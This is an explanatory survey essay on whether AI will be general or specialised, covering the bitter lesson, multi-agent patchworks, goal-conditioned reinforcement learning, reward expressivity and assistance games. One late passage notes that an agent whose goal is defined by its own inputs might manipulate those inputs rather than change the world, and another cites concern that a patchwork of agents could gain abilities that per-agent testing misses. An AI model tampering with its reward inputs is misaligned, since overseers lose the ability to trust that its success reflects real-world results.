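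Computer vision followed this course. Engineers used to hand-design procedures for finding distinctive points in an image. Convolutional networks, which have much less built in, did much better. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that networks with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson but distinguish domain knowledge from domain focus. Domain knowledge is what engineers build into a design, such as the AlphaFold 2 layers that handle distances among three points. Domain focus means devoting the data and computing to proteins alone. They expect engineers to need less domain knowledge as computing grows, but think focus will still help. AlphaFold 3 fits this view because it has less built-in geometry but still only predicts structures.

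Developers can spend a specialist model's whole budget on one subject. A general model can still beat it in that subject if it has a much larger budget, which it may have because customers in many fields pay for it. This is probably why GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT at financial calculations.

Sutton's lesson is about methods, so it doesn't determine how many models to train. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to master chess, Go and shogi, but its developers trained a separate network for each game.

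### Does the brain use one learning algorithm?

Supporters of a single general learner often cite the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex repeats the same basic circuit throughout. On this view, one region processes vision and another processes sound because they receive different inputs.

Experiments on ferrets support this idea. Starting in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a part of the brain that normally relays sound. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animals to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light reached only the rewired side, the ferrets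 usually went to the spout for light.

In 2015 Jacob Cannell drew on such findings and the early successes of deep learning to argue that the brain is a universal learning machine. He proposed that evolution supplied a general learning algorithm and some simple innate drives, and that learning produces most of the brain's specialised abilities.

But genes also determine some of the layout. The rewired auditory cortex was less orderly than a normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source of a signalling protein to the developing cortex of mice, and some of the mice grew a partial second copy of the area that maps their whiskers. Human newborns turn towards face-like patterns within an hour of birth, before they have had much chance to learn what faces look like. The cortex also contains only about a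 fifth of the brain's neurons, and most of the others are in the cerebellum, which has a very different circuit.

A common learning algorithm could still operate within this inherited layout. But even a perfectly uniform cortex would be an example of a shared design rather than shared weights, because an adult's visual and auditory regions have learned different connections.

### The price of generality

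Ebtekar and colleagues show how little accuracy a general predictor has to lose to a specialist. Their starting point is a mixture that averages the predictions of many specialists and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. If a specialist starts with weight w, the mixture's total loss exceeds that specialist's by at most

log₂(1/w) bits.

With 1,000 equally weighted specialists, this comes to about 10 bits, however long the data. Over 10,000 yes/no predictions, that averages at most 0.001 bits per prediction. Over ten predictions, it could average 1 bit, which is the loss from guessing 50% each time. The mixture therefore needs little extra data, but it has to run all 1,000 specialists for every prediction.

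Solomonoff induction extends the mixture to every possible program. A specialist that takes a million bits to specify can be up to about a million bits ahead of the mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues reduce this gap by letting the learner consult existing information, such as the web. A short command to download the specialist may then be enough to specify it. With this access, a specialist can substantially outperform the ideal learner only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks, as a hospital's model might if it learned from private records.

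This result ignores time and memory, which Goldfeder and colleagues base their case on. A general learner that is nearly as accurate as any specialist in theory can still be impossible to run.

### Services instead of a single agent

AI could also do almost everything without any one system doing it all. In 2019 Eric Drexler described this as Comprehensive AI Services. In his model, companies offer many systems as services, each for a bounded task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. People could then automate more tasks without building a single agent that pursues its own goals across all of them.

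Drexler wrote just before foundation models spread, and his model gave little attention to how much separate services can share. Suppose a foundation model costs F to train and c to adapt to each task, while a separate model costs S. For n tasks, the foundation model is cheaper if

n > F / (S − c).

If F is $100 million, c is $1 million and S is $20 million, six tasks are enough for the foundation model to cost less than separate specialists. Once the foundation model exists, automating another task is cheap, so many more might follow quickly. But few companies can afford the initial cost, and a flaw in the foundation model can carry over to every adapted version.

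Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models weaken his argument that general agents would be too complex. He still thinks the services model describes AI well, because companies use fine-tuning and instructions to give general models narrow roles. Smaller, specialised versions also cost less to run. The products people use may therefore remain specialised even if they come from a few general models.

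Gwern Branwen raised a different objection to this kind of arrangement in 2016. He argued that agents will outcompete tools, which give an answer and leave the decision to a person. An agent saves the time a person would take to decide, and it can learn faster by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. The TasteVal results support part of this argument, since Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. But agents that chose their own statistical analyses produced many false discoveries. Branwen's argument is about who makes the decisions, and an agent that makes them can still use specialised services.

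### Patchworks and archipelagos

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They argue that the most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists. The researchers worry that such a system could emerge without anyone planning it or noticing. Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the network can do.

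In their example, a team of agents produces a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinator writes the summary. They say the team has an ability that no single agent has, but one capable agent with search, a document reader and a code interpreter could do all four jobs. When Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal thinking budgets, the single agents usually did as well or better. Teams have a clearer advantage when their members differ in price or have access to different data and tools.

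The paper also relies on the weaknesses of earlier models. According to the paper, most models are limited to software tasks that take people less than three hours, but leading models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes a patchwork less likely to reach general ability before a single model does, though the argument about cost still applies.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that systems of agents learn more efficiently than single models. Let N be the number of training examples, D the number of dimensions in the whole input space, d the largest number that any one task needs, and K the number of agents. Ignoring constants, they estimate the errors as

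single model: N^(−1/D)

system of agents: K · N^(−1/d).

If N is 10¹², D is 24, d is 4 and K is 10, the single model's error is 0.32 and the agents' error is 0.01.

The comparison gives the agents a large advantage from the start, because each receives only the dimensions its task needs and a router almost always picks the right agent. The single model has to learn the whole input space, even though Liao and colleagues assume that real data occupy only small, simpler parts of it. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that with such data, even a method that predicts from the nearest known examples can have an error that depends on the data's local dimension rather than on D. If the same is true of a single network, the agents' advantage in this calculation disappears.

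Liao and colleagues then add a term for routing mistakes and conclude that there is an ideal number of agents. But both parts of their formula, as written, increase with the number of agents, K, so a single agent is best under it unless dividing the work further also reduces d.

Supporters of specialised systems also argue that one set of weights must compromise between tasks, but giving the model an input that identifies the task can remove the need to compromise. Suppose the right answer is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and a model outputs its only weight, w. If the tasks are equally common, setting w to 0 gives the lowest squared error but the wrong answer to both. If the model also receives an input g, which is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, it can output w × g. Setting w to 1 then gives the right answer to both.

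Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real multi-agent systems often fail, which they blame on poorly designed connections between agents. Their case for better-designed systems rests on these derivations rather than on experiments.

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, asks whether a collection of narrow systems would deserve to be called generally intelligent. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, to whom he is responding, think intelligence means solving many problems with a few ideas. Kilov argues that human experts rely mostly on large stores of specific patterns. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and expert bridge players find it harder than novices to adapt to arbitrary rule changes. If people with such narrow skills count as intelligent, he argues, so should an "archipelago of experts" made of millions of specialised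 modules.

His evidence is about people, and some of it suggests a problem for an archipelago. In experiments published in 1980, participants read about an army that splits up and converges on a fortress from several directions. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding tissue, which they could do by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different sides. Only 3 of 15 people found this solution when nobody told them that the story was relevant. In a version where researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem. People could apply the idea but often didn't recognise that it fitted. A system of specialists also needs a way to recognise which expert's knowledge fits an unfamiliar problem, and this may require broad knowledge.

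### Disagreements about facts and about words

LeCun and Hassabis agree that people can learn many things and that no finite system can master every computable task. Hassabis calls this general intelligence and LeCun calls it specialised, so this part of their dispute is about terminology. Kilov's disagreement with Krakauer and colleagues is partly about the word "intelligence", but they also disagree about how often human experts apply an idea from one field to another, which psychologists can measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Under that definition, a single network or a collection of specialists could qualify.

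Definitions also affect judgements of current models. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May 2026 LeCun suggested language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called current models AGI seven years earlier, though he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

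Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how much training on one task makes another easier to learn, and the effect varies by field. They can test whether a team of different models beats one model with the same tools and total compute. They can also test LeCun's claim that language models are the wrong route to understanding the physical world. GPT-6 Astra's robot results give that claim mixed support, because the model followed open-ended instructions well but handled objects imprecisely.

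The economic argument depends on future prices. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even if the most powerful models become much less expensive. But a company also has to choose its specialists, keep them up to date and send each request to the right one. If specialists save the company $1,000 a month but this work costs $2,000 a month, one general model is cheaper.

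## How is a general system told what to achieve?

The one-weight model in the previous section could give opposite answers to two tasks because it received an input g that identified the task. Two values of g are enough for two tasks, but an agent that pursues thousands of goals, including some not seen in training, needs a richer goal representation. Most research on this comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

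### From one reward to many goals

Take a robot in a corridor of five cells. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are to move one cell left or right. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for reaching cell 4, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the best possible values of the five cells are

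0.73, 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0.9.

A good policy moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

These values are right only for cell 4. To send the robot to cell 2 instead, an engineer would have to change the reward and train again. Work on policies that can reach any given state goes back to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate V(s, g), the value of state s when the goal is g. In the corridor, V(s, g) is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps from s to g. A network that learns this pattern from some pairs of cells can apply it to pairs it was not trained on. The resulting goal-conditioned policy takes the state and the goal as inputs, so one set of weights can send the robot anywhere in the corridor.

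### Learning from a missed goal

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal learns nothing until it gets there, which may never happen. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a puzzle in which the state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a randomly chosen row. Forty bits have about a trillion arrangements, so an agent acting at random will almost never find the right one.

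Their solution is to reuse failed attempts. Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 1 with cell 5 as its goal, moves right, right, left and right, and runs out of time in cell 3. None of its moves reached the original goal. But if the training program stores the same four moves again with cell 3 as the goal, the attempt contains a success. This works because the goal influences which moves the robot chooses but not where a move takes it. However, the learning algorithm must be able to learn from moves the robot chose while pursuing a different goal.

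With this change, a standard method solved the puzzle for up to 50 bits, compared with at most 13 without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects. The arm did better with a simple success-or-failure reward than with one that also measured progress. They found that training on many goals can be easier than training on one, even if only one matters, because a failed attempt at one goal shows how to reach another.

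Relabelling can mislead an agent when outcomes depend on luck. If a button opens door A or door B at random, every relabelled attempt will show the button opening the requested door. Replaying the original goals as well corrects some of this error. The method also needs a program to work out which goal a state satisfies, which is easy if the goal is the position of a box but much harder if it is a tidy room.

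### Places, preferences and task vectors

A target state can leave some details open. In the robot-arm tasks, the goal constrains only the object's position, so the arm can end up in any posture. A target state can't represent a preference between routes to the goal, such as avoiding wet floors unless the detour is long, but a reward function can, because it gives every state a number. A full list of these numbers would usually be too long to use as an input, so researchers compress it into a short task vector, z.

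One way to do this uses successor features. A designer first chooses features φ(s) that describe each state, and the agent learns how much of each feature it will encounter under a policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow action a in state s. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights z, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of ψ.

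For example, suppose a delivery robot's features are parcels delivered and metres driven on wet floor. One policy's expected totals are 3 parcels and 5 metres, and another's are 2 parcels and 1 metre. With weights of 10 and −2, the first policy is worth 20 and the second 18. If the owner changes the second weight to −4, they are worth 10 and 16, and the robot can work out without further training that it should switch to the second policy. A universal version trains one policy that takes the weights, z, as an input. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes how to find z by linear regression on the features when the owner has only examples of states with their rewards.

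Successor features can't represent a reward that depends on something the designer left out of the features, such as noise. They can also fail with features that look sensible, such as a robot's x and y coordinates. Any weighted sum of these is greatest at the edge of the room, so no weights can make the centre the goal. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) found that the performance of successor features depended heavily on how researchers constructed the basic features, and that another method, forward-backward representations, did best overall.

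Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced that method, which learns the features too. It trains two networks, F and B. For rewards that depend only on the state, training aims for

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) = M(s, a, s′) / ρ(s′).

M is the discounted time the agent will spend in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z, and ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. None of this requires a reward. When someone supplies a reward r, the agent calculates

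z = average of r(s)B(s) over the training data,

and in each state takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. The value of an action is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. Substituting the first equation turns this sum into F · z. The agent therefore always takes the best action given that it will go on following the same policy, and a policy with this property is optimal.

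The vectors can be added and subtracted. To reach one place while avoiding two others, a user can set

z = B(target) − λ[B(first place) + B(second place)],

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

A short vector loses some information about the reward. The method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero and tends to blur rewards in neighbouring places. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 numbers were enough for navigation. But *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that for the method to be exact for all rewards, the vector needs at least as many numbers as there are pairs of states and actions. The corridor has ten pairs, but a robot arm that moves continuously has infinitely many. With a shorter vector, the estimated values can be wrong by any amount for some rewards, though these may not be rewards anyone wants.

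Training is also circular, because F and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by learning F for the policy that collected the data and then improving on that policy once. A single improvement may not reach the best policy, but their version did 24% better on average across ten control problems. Both versions are designed only for goals that a reward on individual states can express.

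### Goals in words

An instruction can name objects, set an order and include conditions: "Put the cup on the shelf, then close the door, and call me if anything breaks." A target state can't specify the order of events, and a reward can do so only if the state records what has already happened. Words can also describe situations the agent has never seen.

But an instruction usually leaves out exact positions and a test of success. "Find out whether the drug works" didn't specify when the analyst's agent should stop. A system may also understand an instruction without being able to carry it out. GPT-6 Astra, for example, followed open-ended instructions much better than the leading trained robot policies but was worse at precise work. Hindsight relabelling is also harder with words, since a person or another model has to describe what a failed attempt achieved.

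Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, is a compromise between describing a goal in words and specifying a target state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build goals from conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually, which designers can combine in sequence or as alternatives. A maintenance robot's goal might be to complete a series of repair steps in order, or else eventually to find an engineer and report the fault. A program can check exactly whether the robot's actions met a goal written this way, but someone has to translate the instruction into temporal logic and define what counts as finding an engineer.

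### Describing a goal by its distances

Even when the goal is just a target state, there are different ways to represent it. An image of the target includes shadows and other details that don't matter, and doesn't directly show how to get there. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose describing a goal by its temporal distance from every state. If the goal is cell 4 of the corridor, the representation is

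[3, 2, 1, 0, 1],

because the robot needs three steps from cell 1, two from cell 2, and so on.

Park and colleagues prove that this representation has two properties. The first is sufficiency, which means that a policy given only the current state and the vector can do as well as any policy given the goal itself. In cell 2, for example, the robot can move left to cell 1, whose entry is 3, or right to cell 3, whose entry is 1. It should move right, and choosing the lower entry each time takes it to the goal by the shortest route.

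If actions have uncertain results, the robot should choose the action with the highest average of γ^d, where d is the distance to the goal from the resulting state. With γ at 0.9, an action that always leaves the robot two steps from the goal scores 0.81. An action that is equally likely to reach the goal or leave the robot four steps away scores (1 + 0.9⁴)/2, or 0.83, so it is slightly better even though the average distance is the same. In either case the robot has to know where its actions lead, and the vector doesn't include that information.

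The second property is noise invariance. Two photographs of cell 4, one taken by day and one by night, have the same vector because the lighting doesn't change the number of steps. The proof assumes that every observation identifies the underlying state. If the robot could switch the lights on, and the goal required them to be on, lighting would be part of the state and the distances would change.

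Most environments have far too many states for a complete list of distances. Park and colleagues therefore train one network to represent states and another to represent goals, so that multiplying their outputs gives an estimate related to distance. The goal network's output, usually 256 numbers, becomes the input to the policy. They tested this on 13 simulated tasks, in which robots learned from a fixed set of recordings to navigate mazes or move objects. Compared with using the goal's raw description, this method raised average success from 34% to 41%, from 33% to 39% and from 20% to 23% with three learning algorithms.

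The results varied by task. With the first algorithm, success at moving two cubes rose from 35% to 60%, but success at dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot fell from 47% to 31%. On two puzzles with camera images, the policy using the new representation never succeeded, while the policy using raw images succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. The raw-image policy combined the current image with the goal image before processing them. When the researchers made it process the two images separately, as the new method does, it also failed.

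### Does a better goal representation help?

These experiments don't show whether the distances themselves caused the improvement. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in mazes, where a program can calculate exact distances. They replaced the learned representation with distances from up to 256 landmarks and left the rest of training unchanged. Across five tasks with one learning algorithm, mean success was 48% with exact distances and 51% with the learned representation. With a second algorithm, exact distances clearly helped on one of four tasks and made no clear difference on the others.

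They then replaced the distances with random numbers, so each goal cell had its own code but the codes contained no information about distance. The table shows results for a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze. Position features are 256 extra numbers calculated from the robot's own coordinates using waves of different lengths. These numbers make it easier for the network to distinguish nearby positions.

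| Goal representation | Position features | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | No | 15.7 |
| Exact distances | No | 30.0 |
| Random code | No | 31.9 |
| Learned distances | No | 32.2 |
| Raw goal | Yes | 71.0 |
| Learned distances | Yes | 83.9 |

The random code did about as well as the exact distances, and both did better than the raw goal. The policy apparently needed a code that clearly identified the goal, and learned from the recordings how to reach it. This is consistent with the sufficiency theorem, which shows that the vector contains enough information but doesn't guarantee that a particular learning algorithm will use it.

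A better encoding of the robot's own position helped much more, raising success from 32% to 84%. Sakib and colleagues don't know exactly why. A larger policy network made no difference, and just rescaling the coordinates reduced success to 7%.

These tests cover only mazes, and the policy learned from fixed recordings, with coordinates and joint angles as inputs rather than images. Position features did not help with moving objects, where distance-based goals had produced some of their largest gains. They also did not help with a simple point in a maze, whose inputs are already mostly coordinates. The recordings may have covered the mazes well enough for the policy to learn a route to each code. A random code gives no information about how to reach a goal cell absent from training, but distances might provide it. Some comparisons were too imprecise to rule out differences of more than five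 percentage points.

### What a competent agent must know about its world

To use a distance vector, an agent needs to know where its actions lead. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent competent at enough goals has learned this, whatever its architecture or training. Their theorem assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. To count as competent, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal that combines up to n subgoals.

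Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Someone who can observe only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.063 when n is 101 and 0.006 when n is 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the error can be as large as 0.005, which is five times P. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned that the event is possible.

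The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. Suppose each press of a button opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent's goal is either to step left and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses, or to step right and then have it open more than k times. A perfect agent's first step shows which outcome is more likely. If it steps right when k is 7 and left when k is 8, the median number of openings is eight, so the probability is about 0.8. Repeating this for other actions and states produces a world model.

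The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Its definition of a world model is also narrower than Zhu's, which includes any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are competent only at goals one step away. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices.

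Most real agents don't meet the theorem's condition, because they fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues trained such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of subgoals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. If an agent doesn't act at random, competence at goals that offer two alternatives is enough for the theorem to hold. But the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals refer only to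 what it can observe can be optimal without knowing the hidden part of its world. The goals in the theorem also have no deadline, and the result might not hold if slow success counted for less.

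## What must a goal representation contain?

A target state or a list of distances to it can't represent what a robot may damage on the way or when it should give up. A reward can represent more. Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. Researchers have since found tasks that don't fit the hypothesis, and these help to identify what else a goal representation needs.

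### Memory of what has already happened

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for tasks that can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. One of their smallest examples has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, no matter which is which.

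Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for pressing red and blue in room 1, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in room 2. The two acceptable policies earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂ per round trip, and the two unacceptable ones earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Discounting the second room's rewards doesn't change this. Rewarding only red in room 1 and blue in room 2 would wrongly penalise the opposite arrangement. The same problem arises when the task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

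Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This poses a difficulty for a general system, which has to pursue the same goal in different environments.

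The robot with the buttons only needs to remember the last colour it pressed. It can then receive a reward of 1 whenever the next colour is different. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) generalises this kind of memory. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, where events move the agent from one stage to another and the reward depends on the stage. In the paper's example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The robot's position doesn't show whether it has the coffee, so the machine's current stage records this.

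| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Picks up coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

The learning algorithm can use this diagram to break the task into stages and learn from fewer attempts. Because the number of stages is fixed, a reward machine can check that the robot visits a room three times, but not that it visits two rooms equally often over an unlimited period. Temporal logic can also express the coffee task, as a formula that requires the robot to avoid decorations and eventually fetch the coffee and then reach the office. Such a formula is either true or false, whereas a reward machine can give more reward for a better result.

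Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward on single steps is enough. Four of their five conditions are the classic ones under which a person's preferences amount to maximising an expected utility:

- She can compare any two outcomes, even if she finds them equally good.
- Her preferences don't go round in circles.
- Her preference between two outcomes stays the same if she mixes each with the same chance of a third (independence).
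- For any good, middling and bad outcomes, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive to her as the middling one (continuity).

The remaining condition is new and concerns time. It requires that

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where u is utility, t is a first step, h is what follows, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Adding the same first step to two possible futures can therefore weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. The button task breaks this condition, because blue is the better next press after red, and red is the better one after blue.

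If only the four classic conditions hold, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. If such rewards are allowed, the hypothesis rules out almost no behaviour. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that any behaviour maximises some utility over complete histories. If the reward is 1 for every action the agent would take anyway and 0 for all others, even a robot that only twitches pursues its goal perfectly. A goal representation is useful only if it is much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation.

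### Trade-offs, limits and when to stop

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, on which it delivers 4, 6 and 9 parcels a day and breaks 0, 1 and 2 ornaments respectively. The owner allows at most one breakage a day, so she wants the middle route. If a designer subtracts λ from the parcel count for each breakage, the routes are worth 4, 6 − λ and 9 − 2λ. The average value of the two outer routes is 6.5 − λ, which is always more than the middle route's value, so at least one of them beats the middle route whatever λ is.

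Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. A single reward on states and actions can rank policies by several objectives only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of those objectives. This rules out strict priorities, limits, and judging a policy by its worst score, except in trivial cases. A designer could still reward the robot directly for taking the middle route, but she would have to solve the problem herself first. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly because training rarely finds the best one.

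A reward machine can enforce the daily limit by counting breakages, but memory doesn't help with a limit on a probability. Suppose the owner accepts a breakage on at most 1% of days. A slow route delivers 4 parcels a day with no risk, and a fast one delivers 9 with a 1.5% risk, so she prefers the slow route. Now suppose the robot stays at home on a random half of days. The fast route's risk falls to 0.75%, which is within the limit, and it delivers 4.5 parcels a day on average, compared with 2 for the slow route. She now prefers the fast route, although the change was the same for both. This violates the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can violate continuity too.

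Caution about risk causes a similar problem. An agent that maximises expected reward will choose a 50% chance of 11 over a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. A cautious owner may value each extra unit less as the total grows, but the reward for a single step can't depend on the total so far. Skalse and Abate also consider instructions such as "always be able to return to the start". A standard reward usually can't express this requirement, because the agent's path doesn't show whether it could have gone back.

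One remedy is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of rewards can characterise any set of fixed policies. In the button task, for example, one reward can count red presses and another blue, and a policy is acceptable if both totals are above zero. Separate rewards also suit an owner who can't compare two outcomes, such as a fairer result and a more merciful one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward function can't represent a goal that involves such outcomes.

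A goal representation must also specify when the robot has finished. If the robot receives a reward for every parcel, delivering another is always better. A threshold can stop the rewards after the tenth parcel, and a reward machine can end the task at a final stage. The reward machine should have a final stage for failure too, since the office may be locked.

### Doubt about the goal

Owners often can't write down everything they want. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share the reward

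R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The assistant gives each possible goal a probability and revises it after each of the person's actions.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the example of a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Suppose the shapes are equally likely at first, and the person places a block that she would choose 80% of the time if she were building shape A and 20% of the time if she were building shape B. The robot's probability for A rises to 80%, and a second block that favours A equally strongly raises it to 94%. The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the robot's model of how people build.

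Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, applied the idea to building houses in the video game Minecraft. The task had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, learned to build almost nothing, apparently because most blocks it placed were wrong and each wrong block lost it a point. In AssistanceZero, one part of the network predicts which block belongs in each position, and a separate search procedure uses the predictions to choose actions. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

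Human participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks. But it started with the information that the goal was an arrangement of blocks and that every wrong block was equally bad. People who ask for a data analysis, by contrast, may be unsure what would count as a good result.

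### When the concepts change

A goal can also lose its meaning as the agent learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that must keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms as such, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

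De Blanc proposes translating the states of the new model into those of the old one. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. A program searched for a translation under which the two models make similar predictions about what the agent will see and where each action will take it. The best one it found matched the ends of the corridor with each other, new cell 2 with old cell 2, and new cell 4 with old cell 3. It split new cell 3 about equally between old cells 2 and 3. The right end therefore kept its value of 1. If the goal had been old cell 3, the five new cells would have had values of about 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the agent would have gone to new cell 4.

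The translation works because the old model links the goal to observations and to the effects of actions. Without these links, a label such as "cell 3" would give the agent nothing to match in the new model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. A designer could avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same. But the agent might then manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world.

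### How the parts of a goal fit together

Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests thinking of a goal as a model of how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow", because they can score any possible world but usually depend on a few simple features. Goal-models are "local but deep". An architect's idea of a great cathedral, for example, includes how its parts fit together, but may not give a sensible score to a very different building. The architect needs to know which change would bring the work closer to the ideal, much as a rocket keeps correcting its course. Making such corrections works best near the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is far from that goal, and must first choose between very different plans.

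Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and a comment on the post describes problems with a simple version of it. A decision transformer learns to predict what players do in recorded games. To get it to win, a user asks which actions to expect in a game that the player wins. Suppose players choose move A 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose move B 10% of the time and win 90% of those. Among the games they win, A accounts for

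0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09) = 83%.

The model will therefore usually choose A, although B is much more likely to win. A picture of success must come with a way to compare actions by their effects. Another commenter thinks goal-models would help when concepts change, because these models record why each part of the goal matters.

Programs can represent structure more precisely. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. The researchers translated 98 of the games into programs with rules for play and scoring and, where needed, for setup and ending the game. Running such a program on a record of someone's actions produces a score, even for partial success. The games shared many components, such as throwing a ball into a bin. Of the 126 distinct structures, the five most common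 accounted for 47.5% of all uses, and half appeared only once.

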